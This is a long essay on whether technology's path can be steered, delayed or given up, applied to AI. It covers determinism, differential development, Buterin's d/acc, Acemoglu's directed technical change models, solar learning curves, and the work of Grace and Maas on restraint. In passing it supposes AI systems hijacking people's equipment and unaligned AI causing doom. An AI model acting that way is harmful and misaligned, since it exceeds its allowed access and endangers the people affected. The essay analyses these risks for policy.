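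The design of the jet engine was also partly open. Both of these first engines compressed air with a spinning wheel that flung it outwards. For the Messerschmitt 262 fighter, German engineers switched to rows of blades that pushed the air straight back, while the British Gloster Meteor kept Whittle's wheel. Both aircraft entered service in 1944. Rows of blades later became standard on large jets, which a determinist can reasonably count as convergence.

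Decisions about the jet engine mattered most in the short run. Heinkel's jet test aircraft flew in August 1939, days before the Second World War began, but Germany had no jet fighter in service for almost five years. A firm decision to hurry might have given one side jets much earlier in the war. By 1960 that decision would have made little visible difference, because all the major air forces had jets and airlines were buying them.

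Heilbroner mentions a case in which place mattered even more. Makers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then independently in England, but the system took root in neither country because governments weren't interested or the market offered too little incentive. It succeeded in the United States, where it had government support, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

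Another problem is that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's contain only things that somebody invented. Finding out how often an invention arrives as soon as it can would also require a list of inventions that people could have made but didn't. That list is much harder to compile, because most of its entries would have left no trace.

### The technologies that did not arrive on time

Drago gives some examples for the missing list. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. People lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

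Drago's best counterexample is the wheel, which the Mechanize founders list among the things that civilisations all developed separately. People across Mesoamerica knew about wheels and put them on toys, but they built no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull them. Drago answers that people can push handcarts, and that the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. He also points out that the Incas had llamas, which carried loads on their backs. Llamas can pull carts, but carts may not have been worth using on mountain tracks, so the lack of handcarts is harder to explain than the lack of llama carts.

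Drago calls his opponents' view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He objects that the view can't be proved wrong, because if a technology fails to appear, the determinist can say that its advantage was too small or that not enough time has passed. The objection is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues do give a condition, that the technology must bring quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. But to test this, they would have to rank technologies by their advantages before looking at which ones people adopted, and they haven't done so. Their claim also narrows from nearly all technology to a small group of very powerful technologies.

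Drago also argues that people have already changed the pace of AI by choice. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, when it could have kept it for itself. Wealthy donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a non-profit. OpenAI then released ChatGPT although, according to Drago, most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. He thinks these decisions brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, and a gain of several years is easier to believe, because chips were getting cheaper throughout and other people would probably have found a similar route before long.

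Even so, these are all cases of speeding up, as is the American Moon programme, another of his examples. A donor who starts one laboratory can't make the others wait. The competition Dafoe describes favours haste, so evidence that people can accelerate a technology is only weak evidence that they can slow it.

### Delays and the next twenty years

Determinists can accept nearly all of these examples and answer that delays don't change where technology ends up. *Human agency at stake* makes this case in reply to a colleague of its author, who had argued that a few people and moments have so much influence that technological paths diverge. The essay accepts that chance decides how long societies stay on different paths, but holds that the paths converge in the end because some technologies serve their purpose better than others. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, and although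 almost two centuries passed before anyone used one in combat, navies have submarines now. Drago's own examples fit this answer, as he partly admits. Wheels are now common in Mexico City, and engineers have recently worked out how to make Roman concrete again.

This answer may well be correct over several centuries. But if two centuries count as a detour, a twenty-year delay in AI would be too short to notice. Such a delay would still last the rest of a forty-year-old's working life, and it could give people trying to make AI safe several times as long as they would otherwise have. The long-run argument doesn't rule out a delay of this length, since it implies only that the delay would eventually end.

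The way a society reaches an outcome can also matter, even if the outcome is fixed. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author is a self-described "technodeterminist", compares how British colonies became independent. The author thinks the empire was bound to break up. Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, whereas India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. By the same reasoning, a society that reaches full automation quickly has less time to adapt and prepare than one that reaches it slowly.

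Some effects of haste would be permanent. The argument assumes that every path leads to the same outcome, but a path on which humanity dies out does not, and one on which a small group uses AI to take power and keep it may not either. Bostrom's conjecture is conditional on continued human effort, and *Human agency at stake* makes an exception for a world cataclysm. That essay also leaves open how fast people apply a technology and who benefits from it, and most arguments about AI concern these two questions.

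Mechanize can't dismiss delay by arguing that twenty years make no difference in the long run, because then there would be no point in hurrying either. Barnett and colleagues want to hurry because people alive today could then have the medicines, so decades matter to them too. Their reason is a strong one. *Water Above the Ocean* also accepts it, and predicts that opposition to self-driving cars will cause deaths.

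For AI policy, how long restrictions last and what people do in the meantime are therefore more useful evidence than whether the restrictions eventually fail. The Mechanize founders accept that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. Their own examples vary widely in duration. American controls on encryption lasted less than five years against software that anyone could copy, while nobody has developed human cloning in about a generation.

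## The view that direction can be changed without stopping

Delaying a dangerous technology helps most when people use the time to develop defenses against it. If a dangerous virus becomes easy to make in 2040 instead of 2030, the extra decade saves lives mainly by letting researchers finish a vaccine. Getting the vaccine ten years sooner would do much the same. Advocates of differential technological development therefore put more hope in changing the order in which technologies arrive than in halting any of them.

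### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, thought it probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that some people evade may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a little smuggling does little harm. But if the ban is on self-replicating machines that feed on living matter, a single breach could kill everyone.

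He argued that people can still affect how fast each technology develops, and possibly the order in which they arrive. He gave priority to speeding up technologies that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that means speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Work that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral, unless a responsible country does it and gains an advantage over its enemies.

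Bostrom included superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies to hurry, which now looks odd. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that superintelligence could shorten the period in which destructive nanotechnology existed without adequate defences. The physicist Michael Nielsen objects that this works only if superintelligence helps the defenders more than the attackers. Nielsen (2024) recalls in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that in 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI, whereas now it is the other way round. He wonders how far people's views on which technologies are protective simply follow whatever danger is most feared at the time.

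*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and funders. Allan Dafoe, whose account of competition appears above, co-wrote it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from a harmful one. Safety technologies modify the harmful technology, defensive technologies reduce its damage without changing it, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. For a coal-fired power station, equipment that captures its carbon dioxide is a safety technology, a sea wall is a defensive one, and a solar panel is a substitute. For AI, the equivalents might be training a model to refuse to write malicious software, fixing the flaws that malicious software would exploit, and predicting the shapes of proteins with a narrow program instead of a general-purpose agent.

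The approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to have some influence over when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. Their claims became more modest as they revised the paper. By December 2023 they presented the approach as one lens among several and no substitute for wider governance, and they titled the peer-reviewed version *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

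### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, turned the idea into a political programme in November 2023 with his essay "My Techno-Optimism", a reply to a manifesto Andreessen published that autumn. According to Fortune (2023), Buterin agreed that technology had brought great benefits and that fear and excessive regulation had held back fields such as biotechnology, but he wanted more caution about AI. He called his position d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive and also for decentralised, democratic and differential.

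Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack without handing more power to a central authority. He believes free societies tend to thrive when defence is easy, and offers Switzerland as a model. When attack is easy, people live in constant danger or accept a permanent protector. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an epidemic in 2042 that, according to models, could have been five times as severe as Covid. Buildings already filter their air, pocket sensors detect the new virus within a day or so of its sequencing, and ordinary medical facilities can make the vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people take basic precautions, and the outbreak fades within two months without a lockdown.

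Buterin reports that the best objection to his 2023 essay came from people working on AI safety. They said his programme would be fine if the world had fifty years, but general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. Building defences would then take too long, so somebody would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin largely accepted this. He proposed that, if there is very little time, the people who use, supply or develop AI should be legally liable for the harm it does. He would consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, so that everyone with a computer would have a reason to secure it.

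Buterin, a leading advocate of steering technology, also came to want a "soft pause" in reserve in case liability proved too weak. The aim, as quoted by Windows Central, is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by "~90-99% for 1-2 years at a critical period". He sees both liability and the pause as temporary measures, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. He would use the time gained to build defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

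### Why firms improve one technology and neglect another

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are concerned more with who gains from technology than with catastrophe. They argue that new machines raise ordinary wages only if they create useful work for people and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. During the first decades of Britain's factories, output rose quickly while wages barely moved. The gains spread later, once railways and new industries needed more labour and workers had won the right to organise and vote. Acemoglu and Johnson think today's companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into tools that make them more productive. They blame the outlook and incentives of the people in charge, whereas the founders of Mechanize regard this focus on replacing workers as a law of technology.

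Taxes are one of those incentives. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that by the late 2010s the United States taxed labour at about 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. A company could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that was no better at the job.

Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change describes how such incentives affect research. Suppose that inventors can improve either of two technologies, and that each helps workers to make a different good. The profit from improving technology 1, relative to the profit from improving technology 2, is

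(p₁/p₂)^(1/β) × (L₁/L₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices of the two goods, and L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers who would use each technology. The symbol β is the share of each good's value that goes to workers, with the rest going to machines. The first term is the price effect. When a good sells for more, its makers buy more machines for each worker, so the inventor's profit rises faster than the price. The second term is the market-size effect. An invention with twice as many users earns twice as much.

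Let technology 1 be clean energy, with half as many workers as dirty energy, and let β be 2/3, which makes the exponent 1.5. If both kinds of energy sell at the same price, improving clean energy pays half as well as improving dirty energy. Now suppose the government subsidizes clean energy, raising the price its producers receive by 60%. The price effect becomes 1.6^1.5, or about 2.02, and the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.01. Without any ban on dirty energy research, clean energy research has become the slightly better investment.

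What happens next depends on how easily buyers can replace dirty energy with clean energy. As clean energy improves, it gets cheaper, which reduces the reward for improving it further. But the lower price also attracts customers and workers. If the two kinds of energy are close substitutes, the larger market more than makes up for the lower price.

Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous applied this reasoning to climate policy in 2012. In their model, researchers also build on what their own field already knows, so an advanced technology is easier to advance further. With the two fields equally difficult, and leaving aside the current year's improvements, the relative reward works out at

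(A₁/A₂)^(β(ε − 1))

where A₁ and A₂ are the levels the two technologies have reached. The symbol ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. If ε is above 1, research goes to whichever technology is ahead. With β at 2/3 and ε at 3, two of the values the 2012 paper uses, the exponent is 4/3.

| Clean technology's level relative to dirty | Relative reward for clean research | Subsidy needed to make the two equal |
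|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 152% |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 47% |
| 1 | 1.00 | none |
| 1.25 | 1.35 | none |

The subsidy is a percentage added to the profit from clean research. It has to be large at first, then shrinks as clean technology catches up. The government can withdraw it once clean research is more profitable even without it. If subsidised researchers improved clean technology by 4% a year while dirty technology stood still, catching up from half its level would take about 18 years, so a temporary subsidy can still be a long one. Delay makes catching up harder because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime.

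The result depends heavily on ε. With β at 2/3, a temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster in the model only if ε is at least 1.5 and the government acts before the damage is too great. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, research shifts to clean technology but a growing economy still burns more and more dirty fuel, so the intervention has to be permanent. Chris Papageorgiou, Marianne Saam and Patrick Schulte later estimated ε at about 2 in electricity generation and close to 3 in other industries. These estimates are encouraging, but they are not far above the threshold.

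Evidence from cars supports the mechanism. Aghion, Hémous and three colleagues studied carmakers' patents and found that firms facing higher fuel prices invented more for electric and hybrid cars and less for petrol engines. Firms also tended to keep inventing in whichever technology they had worked on before.

The same reasoning suggests that only a substitute is likely to take over a market and sustain its lead. Safeguards such as brakes or methods for checking AI models will never replace the engines or models they make safer. Demand for them may still grow as the main technology improves, but mostly when the buyer is in danger. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, the Comet never really recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. He expects markets to do much worse when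 the harm falls on other people, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. Safeguards against those harms need somebody to keep funding them.

### How solar panels became cheap

Solar power is the best example of a deliberate change of direction. Its economics rest on a pattern that the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936, when he noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. Wright's law, in its general form, is

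C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

where x is the number of units that makers have ever produced, C(x) is the cost of the latest unit, C₁ is the cost of the first, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. The learning rate, the saving from each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, and ten doublings bring the cost down to about 11% of where it started.

Solar panels have followed this curve for almost fifty years. These approximate figures, in 2019 dollars, are based on the series that Our World in Data compiled.

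| Year | Price per watt of panel capacity | Total capacity ever installed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $106 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 2000 | about $6 | about 1.3 gigawatts |
| 2010 | about $2 | about 40 gigawatts |
| 2019 | $0.38 | about 580 gigawatts |

Between 1976 and 2010, the price of solar panels fell by about 21% per doubling. From 2010 to 2019 it fell by about 35%, partly because a shortage of refined silicon had kept panels expensive in the mid-2000s. By the end of 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around ten cents a watt.

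Early solar panels were far too expensive for ordinary electricity supply, so they were sold mainly for satellites and remote sites. Governments then created a larger market. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994. In 2000 Germany required grid operators to buy solar electricity for twenty years at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what a household paid for power. By the end of 2010 Germany had over 17 of the world's 40 gigawatts of solar capacity. German customers paid for this through their electricity bills, and the economic research institute RWI estimated the commitments for panels installed by 2011 at over €100 billion.

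Much of that money went to Chinese factories, which had expanded with cheap credit and local government support to serve the German market. When European demand weakened, China introduced its own guaranteed price in 2011, and by 2015 it had overtaken Germany in total capacity. In 2024 it added about 277 gigawatts, more than twice what Germany had ever installed.

Wright's law alone can't establish that the purchases caused the fall in price. Output and time rose together, so a price that would have fallen anyway as science advanced would produce nearly the same curve. To separate the two, François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American arms production in the Second World War, when demand jumped for reasons unrelated to cost. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to improvement over time. For solar panels, Goksin Kavlak, James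 McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60% of the decline in cost from 1980 to 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. Solar power would probably have become cheap eventually without Germany and China, but considerably later.

The shift to clean power hasn't yet removed the harm from coal. World coal use reached a record in 2024, because demand for energy grew along with the supply of clean power. A cheap substitute makes a limit on coal easier to accept, but the limit still has to be imposed.

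### Knowing which direction is safer

Buyers of solar panels had an unusual advantage because they already knew what was wrong with coal. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can usually change a technology easily while it is young, but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Refrigerator makers thought they were reducing danger when they replaced poisonous ammonia with CFCs, and chemists discovered the threat to the ozone layer only decades later.

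Collingridge recommended choices that people can reverse cheaply if they prove wrong. Sandbrink and colleagues maintain that late correction is also possible, and solar power is an example. That correction took decades and enormous sums, however, and a late correction would not help if the harm had already killed everyone.

AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes so fast that a rule aimed at the right models one year could miss them the next. Buterin points to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model for a reported $6 million, and other developers were shifting some of their spending away from training.

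Even a well-understood technology may not clearly belong on either side. Nielsen found that thoughtful people often considered the answer obvious but gave opposite answers. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but it could tempt that country to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or might let companies and governments influence users' thoughts. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

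Research with a useful aim can also unexpectedly produce something harmful. Bostrom describes how Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The results soon appeared in the open literature. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen (2024) quotes the passage at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* Von Neumann expected that dealing with this problem would take a long series of small, correct decisions rather than a general cure.

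Nielsen accepts that fire-resistant building materials and better aircraft safety engineering plainly reduce risk, and he thinks the same of vaccines in nearly all cases. His doubts are about forecasting the long-run effects of new technologies, including AI safety research, some of which he thinks has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research. It made models better at following instructions, which helped make ChatGPT a commercial success and draw more money into the field. AI companies also argue that they must build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen grants that this may be true of their own systems, but he thinks building them will also lead to more systems that nobody has aligned.

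Even if a very powerful model were aligned so that it obeyed perfectly, a dictator or a doomsday cult could use it to do great damage.

Safety work can be worth doing even if it also advances capabilities, as long as it advances safety more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous capability is 60 months away and adequate safeguards are 72 months away, which leaves a year of exposure. A research method that brings the safeguards forward by ten months and the capability by four cuts the exposed period to six months. If it instead brings the capability forward by twelve months, the exposed period grows to fourteen. Nobody can measure these effects precisely, but researchers can estimate whether a method would mainly help people check a model or sell it.

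### What funders have paid for

Crawford has complained that he hears far more praise for differential development in the abstract than analysis of what to do in particular fields. Biology has some of the specific proposals he wants. Collier and Crawford both cite the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose projects involve very little regulation and include security checks on machines that synthesise DNA, monitoring of wastewater for new viruses, and ultraviolet light that kills germs in indoor air.

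Funders of AI work have also begun to back specific projects, although few use Bostrom's term. In February 2025 the American foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million and chosen some 60 projects. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", without specifying how much would go to each. In January 2026 Buterin set aside 16,384 ether, then worth roughly $45 million, for open and secure software and hardware.

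Apart from the OpenAI Foundation's promise, these sums are small. The whole Alignment Project costs much less than building one leading AI model. Money is also not the only difficulty, because a funder who mistakes a dangerous technology for a protective one can increase the danger. Nielsen therefore wants independent people from varied backgrounds to reassess such projects regularly.

A contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, shows why the judgement may need repeating. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' AI systems searched widely used software for flaws and repaired them without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA arranged for the teams to release their systems as open source, so that hospitals and water companies could benefit. Attackers can use the same systems to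 find flaws without repairing them, so the benefit depends on defenders patching their software first.

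## The view that a dangerous technology can be slowed or left unbuilt

Speeding up defences helps only if a defence is possible, and Bill Joy doubted that it was. In April 2000 Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote an essay in *Wired* about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, all of which might produce things that copy themselves. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. Joy feared that knowledge alone might one day be enough to cause mass destruction.

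He considered building a shield against each danger, but concluded that developing the shields would be at least as dangerous. A nanotechnological defence against runaway replicators, for example, might attack the living world. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He admitted that checking whether companies had given up a technology would be harder, because similar work has legitimate uses and firms want to protect their secrets. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic.

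### Why restraint might be ordinary

Two decades later, most of the people Katja Grace knew who feared extinction from AI still dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that her peers would spend years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine but thought it delusional to ask many people not to build a dangerous one. Her first guess was that people should "probably" try to slow AI, but her main point was that they should think about it before ruling it out.

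She defines slowing dangerous AI broadly, to cover a general slowdown, a shift of effort to less risky work, and a halt to any category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Under this definition, people who favour differential technological development already want to slow some AI work, though they generally call it something else.

Grace starts from the fact that people build very few of the machines they could build. Nobody makes a machine for spreading caviar on roads, because nobody would gain from one. An AI that would probably kill its makers is no more useful to them, so they would have no economic reason to build it if they understood the danger. The argument is weakest in assuming that they would understand it. Grace accepts that they might be mistaken, or might profit for years before the harm arrived.

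People also hold back technologies that would be profitable. Grace lists nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and a good deal of medical research, and guesses that worries about safety or ethics have greatly slowed progress in all of them. Valuable technologies can stall even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to develop the drug, penicillin, until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. But no rich company was pursuing penicillin, so it is a poor guide to AI, which several rich companies are already building.

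Even if these are only delays, as a determinist would answer, delays can be useful. A one-year delay gives eight billion people another year each, and only a tiny part of that time has to go into useful work for the delay to help. Governments that won't talk to each other now may do so later, and public opinion can change very quickly, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force greater than zero as infinitely strong, so that they count a delay as no delay if it can't last forever and a regulation as worthless if it would miss one dangerous project.

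Grace argues that coordination rarely requires a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because everyone knows it would do them no good. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more attractive than modern ones, because it would look odd. Some norms about acceptable speech survive even though few people agree with the reasons for them, because anyone who doesn't condemn an offender risks being condemned too. If people came to regard building very powerful AI as foolish or disreputable, many would stay out of the field without any formal agreement. Countries might also pass similar laws because they had similar reasons to.

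Grace's evidence is that countries with quite different cultures have become cautious about many of the same technologies, though there are exceptions. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary of the project's case studies, points out that building a nuclear power station is much more acceptable in France than in Italy. It suggests that scientists have more influence across borders than the general public does. But scientists' norms can collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

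### When racing makes sense

The usual objection to restraint is that a less careful rival will take the lead. Grace answers with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance that, if either player builds, a disaster occurs and both players lose 10 units. The table gives the average result for one player.

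| Chance of disaster | You build alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 | Do the same as the rival |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 | Don't build |

Only the game with no chance of disaster is a true arms race. Let p be the chance of disaster. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20p, so a player gains by building only if p is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building is the better choice until p reaches 90%.

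Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and the loss assigned to disaster is surely too low. If it were 100 units instead of 10, building alone would be worthwhile only when the chance of disaster was below about 8%. The median machine-learning researcher in the survey Grace cites gave a chance close to that, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. But the larger loss would not reduce the pressure to match a rival who is already building, because in this game a second builder adds no danger, so fear of disaster may be better at preventing a race than at stopping one.

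Grace also built a more elaborate model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one version, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. The other side's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though it will certainly lose the race, because half of the benefit of its safety research passes to the rival and makes the winning AI safer. This result depends on the rival using the research, which Grace's friends doubted it would. She thinks her models probably aren't very good, and claims only that it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower.

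In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace suggested that America might slow down a great deal without first asking China to do the same, which she called a wild proposal. She reasoned that a country that gives up a lead shows it really believes in the danger, whereas one that proposes a mutual promise may still seem to want to race.

### The levers

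Grace thinks that the phrase "slowing down AI" makes people imagine terrorism or an impossibly perfect world agreement. Most of the methods she lists are much more ordinary:

- Avoid advancing AI with one's own career or money, and persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to do the same.
- Negotiate with people who remain unconvinced, pay them to stop, or criticise them in public.
- Warn the public through demonstrations of the risk, journalism and fiction, so that dangerous work acquires a stigma.
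- Organise researchers who think their work might kill everyone, so that they can refuse together.
- Move money and staff from dangerous research to other research, for example from building larger models to understanding existing ones.
- Write precautions for specific future situations and get laboratories to agree to them, as geneticists did at the Asilomar conference in the 1970s.
- Reduce the computing power available for AI, through regulation, trade policy or the choices of sellers.
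- Publish less research that helps other laboratories, or have journals confirm and date a discovery without releasing the details.

Grace told the podcast Hear This Idea that it might be useful to slow AI before it became urgent, because people would get practice and learn that it was possible. She said it would also be easier while nobody in particular stood to make a fortune the following year. One of the hosts worried that people would stop listening if AI were slowed and nothing terrible happened. Grace replied that public trust is more like a bet than a fixed budget, because anyone who proved right about the danger would have more of it afterwards.

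Grace reports Scott Alexander's objection that a campaign by worried people would mainly slow those who listen, meaning America and its most careful companies. She answers that people elsewhere can act too, and that if fear of China was what kept America from slowing down, Chinese leaders might be well placed to propose a mutual slowdown. She also guesses that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence.

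### Technologies that left no trace

Grace drew some of her examples of restraint from a much longer list by Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Maas counted about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people had delayed, held back or abandoned. In an August 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, he argued that restraint is probably more common than it looks.

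People remember the dangerous weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed to prevent them. A weapon that was planned but never built may get only a footnote, and others may have left no public record. Maas argues that even when there is a record, later readers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if success had seemed possible.

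This may well be right, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it, since missing records are consistent with ten forgotten cases or a thousand. Some abandoned projects were also hopeless. Maas accepts that governments often dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and he finds genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. He says many of the 160 cases need much more investigation. He wants restraint available as a backup for AI, but he doesn't claim that it is currently the right policy or that it would be easy, since AI lacks several features that helped in the past.

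### What counts as restraint

Some of Maas's examples don't involve restraint. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, but they hadn't decided against it. A case is good evidence for restraint only if the technology was feasible and someone who wanted it and could build it gave it up for a reason other than cost.

It can be hard to show that somebody able to build a technology wanted it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed eleven merely plausible cases and three that the project had investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The total value at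 stake in those three ran to hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but it wasn't clear who would have received it. A company that finishes a vaccine a month early may save thousands of lives without selling any more doses. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases demonstrate strong resistance to temptation.

Cost can mislead too, because restraint often works by making a technology expensive. AI Impacts says that safety oversight has made American nuclear plants ten times as costly to build. Restraint of this kind can look like failure in the market to anyone who doesn't find out why the price rose.

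### The electric car

The early electric car is a useful test because Maas's readers disagreed about why it declined. In 1900, only about a fifth of the cars produced in America ran on petrol, and the rest were electric or steam. Maas attributed the decline to taste, since buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader found this deeply implausible and blamed batteries, pointing out that their energy density had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another replied that taste and engineering were connected, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand cranking.

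The best evidence points to a different cause. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, the economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) used data on more than 36,000 American car models to estimate why manufacturers chose one kind of engine over another, and found that the slow spread of electricity had mattered a great deal. Their Scientific American article, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, explains that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance, and that by the 1910s they could travel about 90 miles on a charge. But they were hard to charge outside the cities. Private utilities made little money from households, and most homes still had a poor electricity supply or none in the early 1930s, long after the industry had settled on petrol.

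Taalbi and Nielsen also simulated an America in which the grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, and found that electric cars would have done better than petrol cars, especially in large cities. With the 20-year head start, electric cars might have taken 68–79% of the market, according to *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021). A simulation can't prove what buyers would have done, but a range of 90 miles was plenty for driving around a city. The two historians think the most plausible result was a mixture, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars stronger in touring and the countryside. On that view, Maas was partly right about touring and his critic was partly right about range.

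Companies were building and selling electric cars but moved to petrol for commercial reasons, not out of caution, so the electric car is still not an example of restraint. It is much better evidence that the path of technology isn't fixed, since the car industry could have developed differently for decades if power lines had been built on a different timetable.

### Counting cases

People who collect examples of restraint are looking for successes. AI Impacts finds its cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking around and searching. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often people manage it. Popular memory is biased the other way, for the reasons Maas gives, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

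Suppose 60 of his 160 candidates are sound. If only 120 technologies had ever seriously tempted somebody able to build them, people would have resisted half of them. If 6,000 had, people would have resisted one in a hundred. A fairer method would be to take a list of technologies that experts considered feasible and valuable at some past date, and find out what happened to each. One sound case is enough to refute the claim that people never give up a useful technology, but without such a list we can't estimate the odds of their doing it again, even from 60 sound cases.

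### Second thoughts among the converts

Grace's essay seems to have changed what some people did. It ranked ninth by votes among 2022's leading posts in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023), which covers LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. One reviewer there recalled that many people, including the reviewer, took up slowing AI as a goal around the time the essay appeared.

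The same reviewer had since become uneasy about how people pursued it. The arguments that won support were mostly about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romance. Anyone who accepted them would have to oppose much other technology too, and the reviewer regarded technological progress as the main reason for humanity's success. An alliance with people who had those worries was probably still worthwhile, but it was hard to join one without starting to mistake their beliefs for one's own.

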